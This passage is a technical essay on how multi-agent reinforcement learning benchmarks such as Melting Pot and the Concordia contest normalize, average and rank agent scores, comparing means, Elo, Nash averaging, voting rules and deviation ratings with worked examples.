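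Sharing reward would do little for the 16 scenarios on the list. Eleven have a single focal player, who has nobody to share with, and in King of the Hill SC 0 and 1 every member of a team already gets the same reward. That leaves Clean Up SC 1, Commons Harvest: Closed SC 3 and one kitchen. Sharing would matter more in scenarios such as Clean Up SC 4, where the 2021 exploiter lost to prosocial V-MPO without failing outright. But an agent rewarded for others' work has trouble telling whether its own actions helped, and it may learn to do nothing. In the 2021 chemistry game Metabolic Cycles, OPRE's return was 237.9 when its agents trained selfishly and 5.1 when they trained on the group's reward. A careful evaluator would therefore have to train both kinds of exploiter for each scenario and keep the better one, which doubles the number of exploiters to train.

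In Running with Scissors: Repeated, Agapiou and colleagues replaced the failed exploiter with one trained using OPRE, a stronger learner, and it achieved strong results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the random agent and the old exploiter both return 0, the new exploiter returns 5 and the best focal population returns 0.5. That population's score falls from 1 to 0.1, which describes its play much better. The change required another training run for each of the five scenarios. A score of 1 now means matching the best reply that a particular algorithm could find, so the scale changes whenever someone uses a better algorithm. Replacing only the exploiters that do no better than random also leaves the mediocre ones in place. The explanation of the King of the Hill failure suggests another option. The exploiter could start from a population trained in self-play and then continue training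 against the bots, so that it would already have basic skills when it met them.

If human players set the top of the scale, outsiders would understand a score of 1 as the return of a competent person. But Melting Pot needs groups of players. Allelopathic Harvest SC 2, for example, has fourteen focal slots. Evaluators would have to recruit people for more than 250 scenarios, let them practise each game, and decide how much practice makes a player competent.

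Atari researchers took this route earlier. When DeepMind tested its DQN agent on 49 games in 2015, it set 0% at the random-play score and 100% at a professional human tester's score. In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257, the tester 17,298 and DQN 42,684, so DQN's normalized score was about 2,540%. That figure is so high largely because the tester scored only slightly above random play, and the references in Running with Scissors are similarly close. Some researchers later used human world records as the top reference, which made the same agents look much weaker. The random reference is less of a problem in Atari than in Melting Pot, because a random agent in a single-player game has no skilled partners to benefit from.

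Scripted references need no training, and they could fix both ends of the scale. For Coins, a script that takes every coin could mark 0, and a script that punishes defection but otherwise cooperates could mark 1. In the kitchens, a player that stands still in a corner would be a sensible zero. The designers already script some of their bots, but someone would have to write and test a reference for each kind of scenario. A score of 1 would mean playing as well as the designer's script, and a designer can miss good strategies.

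The most principled upper reference is the jointly optimal return, the highest mean return that any set of focal players could get with the given bots. With this reference, no score could exceed 1, and the distance from 1 would show how much improvement is possible. Researchers cannot compute this return for most of these games, because several players act on partial views over a thousand or more steps. They could perhaps estimate it for a simple game like Coins by counting the coins that appear.

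Even an exact optimum would be a slightly unfair reference for agents that don't know which bots they have met. In the Repeated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma substrate, the SC 4 partner forgives one defection but defects for the rest of the episode after a second, so the optimal player defects once and then cooperates. Agapiou and colleagues point out that a focal player can't know whether it has met this partner or the one in SC 3, which retaliates after a single defection, and they consider cooperating throughout the better choice in practice. A population that always cooperates would score below 1 in SC 4. Exploiters have the same advantage as the optimal player because they train on the scenario itself.

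## Averaging over scenarios and substrates

An evaluation of one population on Clean Up produces nine scores, and an evaluation on the whole suite produces more than 250. To rank algorithms or contest entries, evaluators combine these scores into one, usually in up to four steps.

1. Within a scenario, they average the focal per-capita return over episodes.
2. If they trained several populations with the same algorithm, they average over the training runs. Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm once per substrate in 2021, and Agapiou and colleagues trained each one three times in 2022.
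3. They normalize the result and average over the scenarios of a substrate.
4. They average over substrates.

As long as every step is an arithmetic mean, normalizing before or after the first two averages gives the same result, because the mean of normalized episode scores equals the normalized mean return. The order matters once someone caps scores or takes a median. Suppose a population scores 0 in three of every four episodes and 4 in the fourth, for a mean of 1. Capping scores at 1 after averaging leaves the result at 1, but capping each episode first lowers it to 0.25.

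### Unequal numbers of scenarios

Evaluators can also merge the last two steps into a flat mean, which adds up all the scenario scores and divides by the number of scenarios. With $K$ substrates, $n_k$ scenarios in substrate $k$ and a score $s_{kj}$ in its scenario $j$, the two averages are

$$A_{\text{flat}} = \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{j} s_{kj}}{\sum_{k} n_k}, \qquad A_{\text{sub}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} s_{kj}.$$

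Averaging over all scenarios at once gives the same result as averaging within each substrate first if every substrate has the same number of scenarios. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists the contest's 22 public scenarios, which were divided very unevenly among the substrates.

| Substrate | Public scenarios | Weight in the flat mean | Weight in the mean of substrate means | Weight of one scenario in the mean of substrate means |
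|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 3 | 13.6% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Clean Up | 9 | 40.9% | 25% | 2.8% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 6 | 27.3% | 25% | 4.2% |
| Territory: Rooms | 4 | 18.2% | 25% | 6.3% |

This difference can change which of two teams ranks higher. Suppose team P has mean scores of 0.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 on the four substrates, in the order of the table, and team Q has 1.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. P leads in the flat mean, 0.87 to 0.73, because it is strong on Clean Up, but Q leads in the mean of substrate means, 0.83 to 0.75.

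A flat mean over scenarios gives more weight to substrates for which the designers happened to write more tests. Five of the nine Clean Up scenarios pair the focal players with reciprocators, and those five together outweigh all of Allelopathic Harvest or all of Territory: Rooms. Averaging by substrate instead gives more weight to types of game that appear in more substrates. Of the roughly fifty substrates in the 2022 suite, fifteen put a small payoff-matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors on a map and seven are kitchens, so these two families make up more than 40% of the average.

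Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as a population's average return over a probability distribution of scenarios. Under that definition, the weights represent how often agents will meet each situation. But they report only that they averaged the scores "across scenarios and substrates", which could mean equal weight for each scenario or equal weight for each substrate. The final round used 51 scenarios on four substrates, and 51 is not divisible by four, so the two methods would have given different averages. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), which presents a method for comparing optimization software, asks researchers to state the weighting rule before they interpret any ranking. It gives each family of test problems at each size equal weight, though it notes that equal weight per run may be right for another purpose.

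### The references act as weights

Even with equal nominal weights, a scenario affects the average more when its references are closer together, so the contest's change of references could have reordered teams. In the following example, random play earns 0 in both scenarios, and only the second exploiter's return changes.

| Agent | Raw returns | Average with exploiters at 10 and 100 | Average with exploiters at 10 and 50 |
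|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 and 80 | (0.50 + 0.80)/2 = 0.65 | (0.50 + 1.60)/2 = 1.05 |
| Y | 9 and 50 | (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.70 | (0.90 + 1.00)/2 = 0.95 |

Y is ahead of X if the second exploiter learned its scenario well and behind if it learned badly, even though neither agent's play changes. Exploiters on Melting Pot often learn badly, so this reversal can easily happen.

Computer engineers met the same problem when they compared machines by their speed relative to a baseline machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean instead, which multiplies $n$ scores and takes the $n$-th root. When the low reference is 0, the high references separate out:

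$$\sqrt{\frac{R_1}{H_1}\cdot\frac{R_2}{H_2}} = \frac{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}{\sqrt{H_1 H_2}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every agent, so it can't affect their order. X scores 0.63 and Y scores 0.67 with the strong exploiter, and they score 0.89 and 0.95 with the weak one. Y leads by the same ratio both times.

The geometric mean doesn't carry over to Melting Pot, mainly because scores there can be negative. The geometric mean of 0.5 and −0.5 is the square root of −0.25, which is not a real number, while two scores of −0.5 would give 0.5. Zeros are nearly as bad, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero, and on the worst-to-best scale the worst agent in each scenario scores exactly 0.

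The geometric mean also protects rankings only against changes in the high reference. Suppose the random agent's return in the first scenario drops from 0 to −15. X and Y are then 20 and 24 points above the floor in that scenario, and still 80 and 50 points above the floor in the second. The products become 1,600 and 1,200, so X now ranks above Y. Melting Pot's floors vary widely between scenarios, and in Coins they are far below zero.

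Clipping would keep the scores positive, as the geometric mean requires. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time-series forecasting, clips each model's error relative to a baseline to between 0.01 and 100 before taking the geometric mean, and its ranking doesn't depend on the baseline as long as all values stay inside those limits. On Melting Pot, many scores would fall below any sensible lower limit, so the result would depend heavily on the limit chosen. A population with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 would get a geometric mean of 0.32 with a lower limit of 0.01 and 0.56 with a lower limit of 0.1.

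Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, advises choosing a mean by whether absolute or relative changes matter for the quantity of interest. The arithmetic mean treats a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 the same as a rise from 1.0 to 1.1, while the geometric mean treats the first as a doubling. Nematallah also calls normalizing to a baseline unnecessary at best when the aim is to measure performance. Melting Pot has to normalize because the raw returns of different games have no common unit, but its designers can keep the references fixed and publish them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also rescales benchmark results between a low and a high reference, without clipping, and treats aggregate scores as directly comparable only if they use the same references. The model's developers replaced the high reference with stronger models during development, so their early and late aggregates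 are not on the same scale.

### The contest's three phases

The 2023 contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, and 73 teams submitted agents in its first phase.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Episodes per submission | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 88 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalization | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 240 | 23 | 8 |
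| Final evaluation | all 51 held-out | 80 | 4,080 | 23 | 8 |

During development, teams could inspect the bots and submit twice a day. For the ten-day practice phase, the organizers drew three held-out scenarios at random from each substrate. Teams could see their scores on these twelve scenarios, but not the bots in them, and could adjust their agents. In the final phase, each team chose up to three of its existing submissions, and the best one determined its rank.

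The twelve practice scenarios were among the final 51, so teams had received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test. The practice phase had three scenarios per substrate, so the flat mean weighted substrates equally and matched the mean of substrate means. In the other two phases, the flat mean weighted substrates unequally, and the two means differed. If the organizers used the flat mean, a team that was strong on Clean Up could therefore lose ground between the first and second phases without playing any worse.

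The final ranking favored teams with uneven results. Trivedi and colleagues found that the top two teams did very well on a few substrates and badly on others. They concluded in hindsight that ranking submissions on each substrate separately would have prevented teams from winning this way. They also suspect that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had intended, which would have helped teams that tuned their agents to particular substrates.

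A team could place near the top without a working agent on every substrate. Team Rookie, whose method the organizers include among the top six, had swapped the codes for red and blue berries in Allelopathic Harvest and discovered the mistake on the last day. It did poorly on that substrate, but its scores on the others made up for it.

### Uneven and steady teams under different summaries

Suppose team A has substrate scores of 2.8, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and team B scores 1.1 on all four.

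| Summary | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Median | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Interquartile mean (mean of the middle half) | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Mean after clipping scores at 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Worst substrate | 0.50 | 1.10 |

A ranks first only by the mean, and its best substrate contributes 0.7 of that 1.2 mean. Without that substrate, A's mean falls to 0.67 and B's stays at 1.1. The median and the interquartile mean are the same here because, with four scores, both average the middle two.

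The mean is the right choice for someone who expects to encounter the four substrates equally often and values a point of normalized score the same in each. The second condition is unlikely to hold on Melting Pot, because a score of 2.8 can come from very good play or from very weak baselines.

Each alternative discards information. Clipping at 1 ignores any improvement on the best baseline, so a team with 1.1 everywhere ties with a team with 3.0 everywhere. The interquartile mean can hide a very low score. A team with scores of 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and −5 gets 1.10, the same as B, although its mean is −0.43. This is a serious fault in a benchmark that tests how agents cope with unfamiliar co-players, because careful developers most want to find out whether their agents fail badly against one kind of co-player. The worst score shows such a failure but ignores all the other scores, and it is very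 sensitive to a faulty reference in a single scenario.

The case for the interquartile mean comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They compared summaries of results on Atari and other single-agent benchmarks. A few games can dominate the mean: on the Atari game James Bond, two of the algorithms scored more than 50 times the gap between random and human play. The median has the opposite fault, since scores of zero on nearly half the games leave it unchanged. The interquartile mean pools the scores of all training runs on all games, drops the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. On 55 Atari games, the order of the algorithms depended on which summary the researchers used, so they recommend reporting several others beside it:

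- The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target, usually 1. A's gap is 0.25 and B's is 0.
- The probability of improvement is the chance that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task. If the scores above contained no noise, it would be 25% for A over B.
- A performance profile plots, for each threshold, the share of runs that score above it. All of B's scores and half of A's are above 0.9, while a quarter of A's and none of B's are above 2. The two curves cross, so neither team is better at every threshold.

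The contest organizers recomputed their ranking with the interquartile mean. The teams stayed in the same order, though their scores were much closer together, and the organizers took this as support for the ranking. But they trimmed episodes, while the finding about the top two teams concerns substrates. If they trimmed within each scenario, the check shows that a few unusually good or bad episodes did not produce the order, but it can't show whether a few substrates did. For example, if A earns 2.8 in every episode on its best substrate, dropping the best and worst quarters of those episodes leaves 2.8, and A still wins with 1.20.

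Pooling each team's 4,080 episodes before trimming would be a different test, because it would remove most of the episodes from the team's best and worst scenarios. With equal numbers of episodes per substrate, A would drop to 0.75 and lose. The appendix describes the procedure only as an interquartile mean "over episodes". A direct check would drop the highest 12 and lowest 12 of each team's 51 scenario scores and average the other 27. Removing one substrate at a time and checking whether the order changes would be even simpler.

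The choice of average doesn't always change a ranking much. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle long texts, combines three category scores with a harmonic mean, which penalizes a weak category heavily. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54. Yet switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of the 26 models by more than three places, presumably because models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. The choice makes the most difference when scores are uneven, as they were for the top two teams in the contest, which were strong on some substrates and weak on others.

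Ranking teams on each substrate would limit how much one substrate can add, because first place counts the same whether a team wins by 0.1 or by 1.7. B would be first on three substrates and A on one. However, ranks discard the size of each lead and can change when another team enters. Many voting rules have the same drawbacks.

### Noise from episodes and from training

An aggregate score's margin of error depends on what the evaluator repeated. Running more episodes with the same agents reduces the noise from chance events in the game and from the random draw of players, but not the variation between training runs. Agents retrained with a different random seed may behave quite differently.

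Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of the true score between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation between episodes of one run. With $r$ runs and $e$ episodes per run, the standard error in a scenario is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{r\,e}}.$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs and 0.5 between episodes within a run (invented values), one run with 80 episodes has a standard error of 0.21, and even unlimited episodes would only reduce it to 0.20. Three runs with 27 episodes each, 81 in total, have a standard error of 0.13.

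Trivedi and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for the twelve leading teams and find very little overlap. Since each team submitted finished agents, repeated episodes can only show that these agents scored differently on these scenarios. They can't show that one training method is better than another, although the contest's stated unit of evaluation is the method that produces a population. Entries made of hand-written rules, including the winner's, had no training run to repeat. The intervals also don't account for the choice of scenarios, so the same agents might rank differently on another set of 51.

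Agarwal and colleagues measured how much luck in training affects results by training five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and then drawing small samples of those runs. Researchers in that field had mostly reported results from 3 to 5 runs. The median score varied so much between samples that reliable comparisons would have taken about 50 to 100 runs. With 5 runs, the median was also biased, and for one algorithm the bias was more than a third of its average lead over a rival.

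*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends a stratified bootstrap as a practical way to estimate the uncertainty in an aggregate score from a few runs. For each task, the researcher draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then computes the aggregate score from the resampled runs and repeats the procedure many times. The middle 95% of these scores forms the confidence interval. The intervals were accurate with 10 runs per task but too narrow with 3, the number used in *Melting Pot 2.0*.

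In Melting Pot, each training run is scored in every scenario of its substrate, so one unlucky run can lower all nine Clean Up scores together. Resampling each scenario separately would treat those scores as independent and make the confidence interval too narrow. Resampling whole runs, with all their scenario scores, avoids this.

The ranking of algorithms by average score can change considerably, as it did between the first two Melting Pot papers. In 2021, V-MPO came first, OPRE second and A3C last. In 2022, A3C (renamed ACB) came first, ahead of V-MPO and then OPRE.

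Agapiou and colleagues think the main cause is PopArt, the layer that rescales learning signals. V-MPO had it in both years, while ACB got it only in 2022. OPRE also got it in 2022 but still came last. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that PopArt may have helped ACB more than OPRE, that the new scenarios may be harder for OPRE, and that the change in computing setup may have affected the two algorithms differently. OPRE also used a very simple method to combine information about several opponents, which probably hurt it in games with many players. Agapiou and colleagues did not tune each algorithm carefully, and they warn readers not to treat the results as definitive.

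The averaging may also have contributed to ACB's rise. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues found that the three algorithms performed similarly in mixed-motive games, while V-MPO was ahead in competitive games like King of the Hill. King of the Hill was one of 21 substrates in 2021 and one of about 50 in 2022, so its weight in a mean of substrate means fell by more than half. The references also changed, and the 2021 ranking is based on a single training run per substrate. Training the 2022 version of ACB with and without PopArt, and scoring both on the same scenarios with the same references, would show how much of ACB's rise came from the algorithm.

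## Ranking agents by Elo, Nash averaging and voting

Averaging scores over scenarios requires a common scale and a set of weights, and the choice of either can change which agent ranks first. Researchers have tried three other ways to rank agents from a table of scores. Elo ratings treat the scores as results of matches between agents, Nash averaging uses a game to choose the weights, and voting rules combine the rankings from each scenario into one. Suppose three agents get these invented normalized scores in three scenarios.

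| Agent | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.73 |

A has the highest mean because of its 1.8 in scenario 1, although it comes last in scenario 2.

### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess. Each player $i$ has a rating $r_i$, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score, which is the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$:

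$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives about 76%. After each match the rating changes by

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K\,(S_{ij} - p_{ij}),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ is usually 16 or 32. With $K = 32$, a player rated 1600 gains about 8 points for beating a player rated 1400 and loses about 24 for losing to it.

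To rate the agents in the table, an evaluator first has to define a match. The simplest way is to compare every pair of agents in every scenario and give the win to the higher score. A then beats B in scenarios 1 and 3, B beats C in 1 and 2, and C beats A in 2 and 3. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that if all matches are processed together, the ratings stop changing when each agent's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Here every agent won three of its six matches, so all three end up with the same rating, say 1500. Elo therefore predicts 50% for every pair, because one rating per agent cannot represent a cycle in which each agent beats one opponent two times out of three and loses to the other just as often.

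When every agent meets every other equally often, Elo ranks them by total wins, regardless of the margin of each win. The ratings are more useful when agents have faced different sets of opponents, as chess players have.

Elo ratings also depend on the mix of comparisons. If the evaluator counts scenario 1 twice, A's rating settles at about 1560, B's at 1500 and C's at 1440. Adding copies of an agent can also change the ratings. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have equal ratings. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating by 63 points and raises B's by 63, because A now loses to two opponents and B beats two.

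Leibo and colleagues computed Elo ratings separately for the competitive substrates and for the rest of the 2021 suite, and showed both beside the average score. Separate ratings make sense because two populations can play each other in King of the Hill and one of them wins, whereas "winning" in Clean Up would only mean collecting more apples than another population did alongside the same bots. A single rating would also have weighted competitive and other results by the number of substrates of each kind. But Leibo and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, which hides whether first and last place were 10 points apart or 300. They call their ranking a simple evaluation and warn that any ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes.

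### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging so that evaluators would not have to choose the weights or remove redundant tests by hand. It works as a game between two imaginary players. One chooses an agent, or a probability for each agent, and tries to get a high score. The other chooses scenarios in the same way and tries to keep that score low. With the scores in a matrix $\mathbf{S}$, agents in rows and scenarios in columns, they solve

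$$\max_{\mathbf{p}} \min_{\mathbf{q}} \; \mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{S}\,\mathbf{q}.$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own probabilities. The scenario weights are the equilibrium probabilities $\mathbf{q}^*$, and each agent's Nash average is its weighted mean score, $\mathbf{S}\mathbf{q}^*$.

In the example, the scenario player never picks scenario 1, because every agent does better there than in scenario 2. If it always picked scenario 2, its opponent would answer with B and get 0.8. If it always picked scenario 3, the answer would be C and 0.7. It does best with a weight of 0.75 on scenario 2 and 0.25 on scenario 3:

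$$\text{A: } 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275, \qquad \text{B: } 0.6 + 0.025 = 0.625, \qquad \text{C: } 0.45 + 0.175 = 0.625.$$

B and C tie for first, and A, which had the best mean, comes last. The agent player puts 1/8 of its probability on B and 7/8 on C.

Duplicating a scenario doesn't change the agents' Nash averages. A copy of scenario 1 would get no weight, like the original. A copy of scenario 3 gives the scenario player no new option, since it could already put any weight on that column. It can now split the 0.25 between the two copies in any proportion, so there are many equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues pick the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most even spread of probability, which gives each copy 0.125. The mean, by contrast, changes with every copy. In another of their examples, three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks, and adding a close variant of the third task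 changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the order.

Nash averaging still needs scores in comparable units. Suppose the random agent returns 0 in scenario 3, and researchers train a better exploiter there that earns twice as much as the old one. All scores in scenario 3 are then halved. The scenario player now puts all its weight on scenario 3, and the Nash averages become 0.35 for C, 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B, so B goes from joint first to last even though its play hasn't changed. If the scores in scenario 3 shrink gradually, B stays level with C until they have fallen by about 14%, and then its average drops from 0.60 to 0.09 at once. Faulty references would distort the averages even more. On the random-to-exploiter scale, V-MPO scored about −3237 in King of the Hill SC 1, which would take more than 3 points off its average even if that scenario had a weight of only 0.1%.

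Nash averages can also rest on very few tasks. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) applied the method to eight agents on 54 Atari games. Four agents tied for first place, and only four games had any weight. When they added a random agent and human scores, a different four tied, and the weight moved to four games, only one of them from the first set. They note that with raw scores, all the weight would have gone to Skiing, a game where the rewards are large negative numbers. They found the same pattern on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, where the method put 86.5% of the weight on the only task where GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

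Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues found that human players tied with the best agents on Atari, and took this as a sign that the benchmark contained too many games that suited the agents of the time. A similar result on Melting Pot could show which co-players still defeat every algorithm. But Balduzzi and colleagues concede that Nash averaging takes control away from the evaluator, that it is only as good as the data, and that its adversarial view may not suit every use.

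### Voting

A voting rule treats each scenario as a voter and the agents as candidates. Scenario 1 gives the ballot A, B, C, scenario 2 gives B, C, A and scenario 3 gives C, A, B. Lanctot and colleagues compare nine rules for combining such ballots, including these four:

- The Borda count gives an agent one point for every agent ranked below it on each ballot.
- Copeland's method counts how many opponents an agent beats on a majority of ballots, with half a point for a tie.
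- Ranked Pairs sorts the head-to-head majorities by size and accepts them one by one, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted.
- Maximal lotteries turn the majorities into a game, in which choosing A against B pays the number of ballots that prefer A minus the number that prefer B. The equilibrium gives each agent a probability of being chosen.

All four rules give a three-way tie on the example. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two ballots to one. An agent that beat each of the others head to head would be the Condorcet winner, and the last three rules would rank it first. The Borda count might not.

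The next table shows how the four approaches respond to the two changes already described.

| Method | Original scores | Scenario 1 counted twice | Scores in scenario 3 halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A 0.83, C 0.73, B 0.70 | A 1.08, B 0.83, C 0.78 | A 0.75, B 0.68, C 0.62 |
| Elo | all 1500 | A 1560, B 1500, C 1440 | all 1500 |
| Nash average | B and C 0.625, A 0.275 | no change | C 0.35, A 0.25, B 0.05 |
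| Borda count | 3 points each | A 5, B 4, C 3 | 3 points each |

Voting needs no common scale, so Melting Pot's evaluators could rank raw returns without needing hundreds of exploiters. But ballots omit the margins between agents. A's lead of 0.6 over B in scenario 1 counts the same as B's lead of 0.2 over C in scenario 2, and a lead of 0.001 that comes from noise would count the same as either. Voting rules accept ties, so an evaluator could record one wherever two confidence intervals overlap. Ballots also don't measure absolute skill, so the best of several defectors in Coins would still rank first.

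Adding a third agent can change the order of two others. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C in three scenarios and B, C, A in two. With only A and B in the comparison, A wins by three scenarios to two. With C included, the Borda count gives B 7 points and A 6. Copeland's method and Ranked Pairs still put A first here, because A beats both rivals head to head. But adding an agent can also change the results of these two methods when the majorities form a cycle. In the original example, A beats B when only those two are compared, but they tie once C is added.

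No voting rule has every desirable property. If an agent ranks first on the Clean Up scenarios and first on the Territory scenarios, an evaluator would want it to rank first on the two sets combined. Social-choice theorists call this property population consistency. The Borda count guarantees it, but no rule that always picks a definite winner can guarantee both population consistency and a win for the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries satisfy both because they return probabilities. Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries partly for this reason, but they leave the choice of rule to the evaluator.

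The choice of rule matters more in some settings than in others. On the 54 Atari games, all nine rules put the same agent first, and only one of the eight agents changed its place relative to the others. Lanctot and colleagues also tested voting on Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals. They ranked players by their results in about 28,000 past games and used the rankings to predict the finishing order in 3,000 others. Copeland's method and two versions of approval voting, which counts how often a player finishes in the top two or three, made significantly fewer errors than Elo, while the Borda count made more.

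### Copies of agents and copies of scenarios

Under Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries, a developer can't change the ranking by entering ten near-identical versions of one agent. Duplicating a scenario can change it, because an extra scenario is an extra vote. Lanctot and colleagues accept this intentionally, arguing that if copying a task changed nothing, an evaluator would have no way to give an important task more weight. For Melting Pot, the question is whether the five Clean Up scenarios with reciprocating bots are one test repeated five times or a deliberate emphasis on reciprocity. An evaluator who uses voting can decide this openly, for instance by giving each of the nine Clean Up scenarios a ninth of a vote. Nash averaging would weight the scenarios using only the scores, and scenarios that are merely similar would not count as exact copies.

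Nash averaging's guarantees hold only for two players with exactly opposed interests. With more players or mixed motives, a game can have many Nash equilibria with no obvious way to choose among them, and there is no efficient way to compute them in general. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the invariance to copies to any number of players and any payoffs. It replaces the Nash equilibrium with a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws one combined choice for all players from a known distribution, and no player would gain on average by ignoring the mediator and committing to a fixed choice.

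A strategy's deviation rating is the average change in payoff for a player who ignores the mediator and always uses that strategy. Under the equilibrium distribution $\sigma^*$, strategy $a'$ of player $p$ gets

$$r_p(a') = \sum_{a} \sigma^*(a)\left[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\right],$$

where $G_p$ is the player's payoff, $a$ is the combined choice and $a_{-p}$ is the part of it that the other players make. No rating is above 0, and the best strategies are closest to it. To find the ratings, Marris and colleagues

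1. choose the distribution that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible,
2. fix the ratings of the strategies that prevent it from going lower, and
3. repeat this for the remaining strategies until each has a rating.

Each round is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The ratings are unique even when several distributions produce them.

In the example of three agents and three scenarios, the deviation ratings are 0 for B and C and −0.35 for A, the same gap as under Nash averaging. The two methods agree because the game has two players with opposed interests. Halving the scores in scenario 3 changes the results of both methods, so deviation ratings still need comparable units across scenarios. They become more useful when the scenario player has an aim other than opposing the agent player, such as choosing tests that separate the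 agents well. Marris and colleagues make a similar suggestion for the prompts on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of language models.

### The 2024 Concordia contest

A successor to the 2023 contest shows how much the ranking rule can matter on a cooperation benchmark. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition for language-model agents in text scenarios simulated by the Concordia software, such as haggling over fruit, organizing a strike or negotiating an alliance between villages. The 25 teams wrote code around the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the organizers tested the resulting agents on 14 held-out scenarios in resident and visitor modes.

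They rescaled each raw score with the theoretical minimum and maximum of its scenario. These limits don't depend on which agents took part or on how well an exploiter learned, so they avoid many of the problems with Melting Pot's references. The limits may be impossible to reach with the given co-players, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean an agent played badly. The average agent scored 0.426.

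The organizers ranked agents by Elo, mainly because it is simple and widely used. They add that the substrates have randomized settings, which make raw scores hard to compare across agents and scenarios. They acknowledge that Elo is sensitive to noise when agents are closely matched, and they recomputed the ranking with three voting rules. One was iterative maximal lotteries, which removes the winners of each round and repeats the vote among the rest. They also tried an experimental method, Evaluation without Aggregation, which does not first average over repeated runs of a scenario. The table gives the first-phase places of seven entries, with shortened names.

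| Entry | Elo | Iterative maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Evaluation without Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 2 (tied) |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 (tied) |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 13 |
| loss_aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 (tied) |
| best_option | 6 | 7 | 7 (tied) | 4 | 6 |
| v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2 (tied) | 6 (tied) | 9 |

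The top five agents by Elo played a final with each other and a baseline agent supplied by the organizers. Fifth place had 1562 points and sixth had 1558, so Elo predicted that fifth would beat sixth 50.6% of the time. The winner, cgcal, would have missed the final under Ranked Pairs or Evaluation without Aggregation. In the final, Elo and the voting rules all rank cgcal first, fluffyagent second and loss_aversion third. Smith and colleagues write that the top three were consistent across all methods, but their tables show this only for the final.

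The final also shows how much an Elo rating depends on its pool. Cgcal placed fourth in the first phase with 1564 points and first in the final with 1561. The six finalists' ratings average exactly 1500, as they would in a pool of much weaker or much stronger agents. Megamind fell from first to last, behind the baseline, though the voting rules put it fourth. Its co-players had changed from the organizers' agents to the other finalists, so its fall could reflect a real weakness with those partners as well as noise.

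Two of the organizers' methods, Ranked Pairs and iterative maximal lotteries, resist cloned agents, and a contest rule disqualified multiple entries from one participant. Duplicated scenarios can still affect the ranking under all of their methods. Fourteen scenarios can't be divided equally among five substrates, so some substrates had more influence on the ranking than others. Nash averaging and deviation ratings would remove the effect of exact copies, and the contest's fixed minimum and maximum would give either method a scale that stays the same when a new agent enters.

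## Cooperation, exploitation or competence behind a high score

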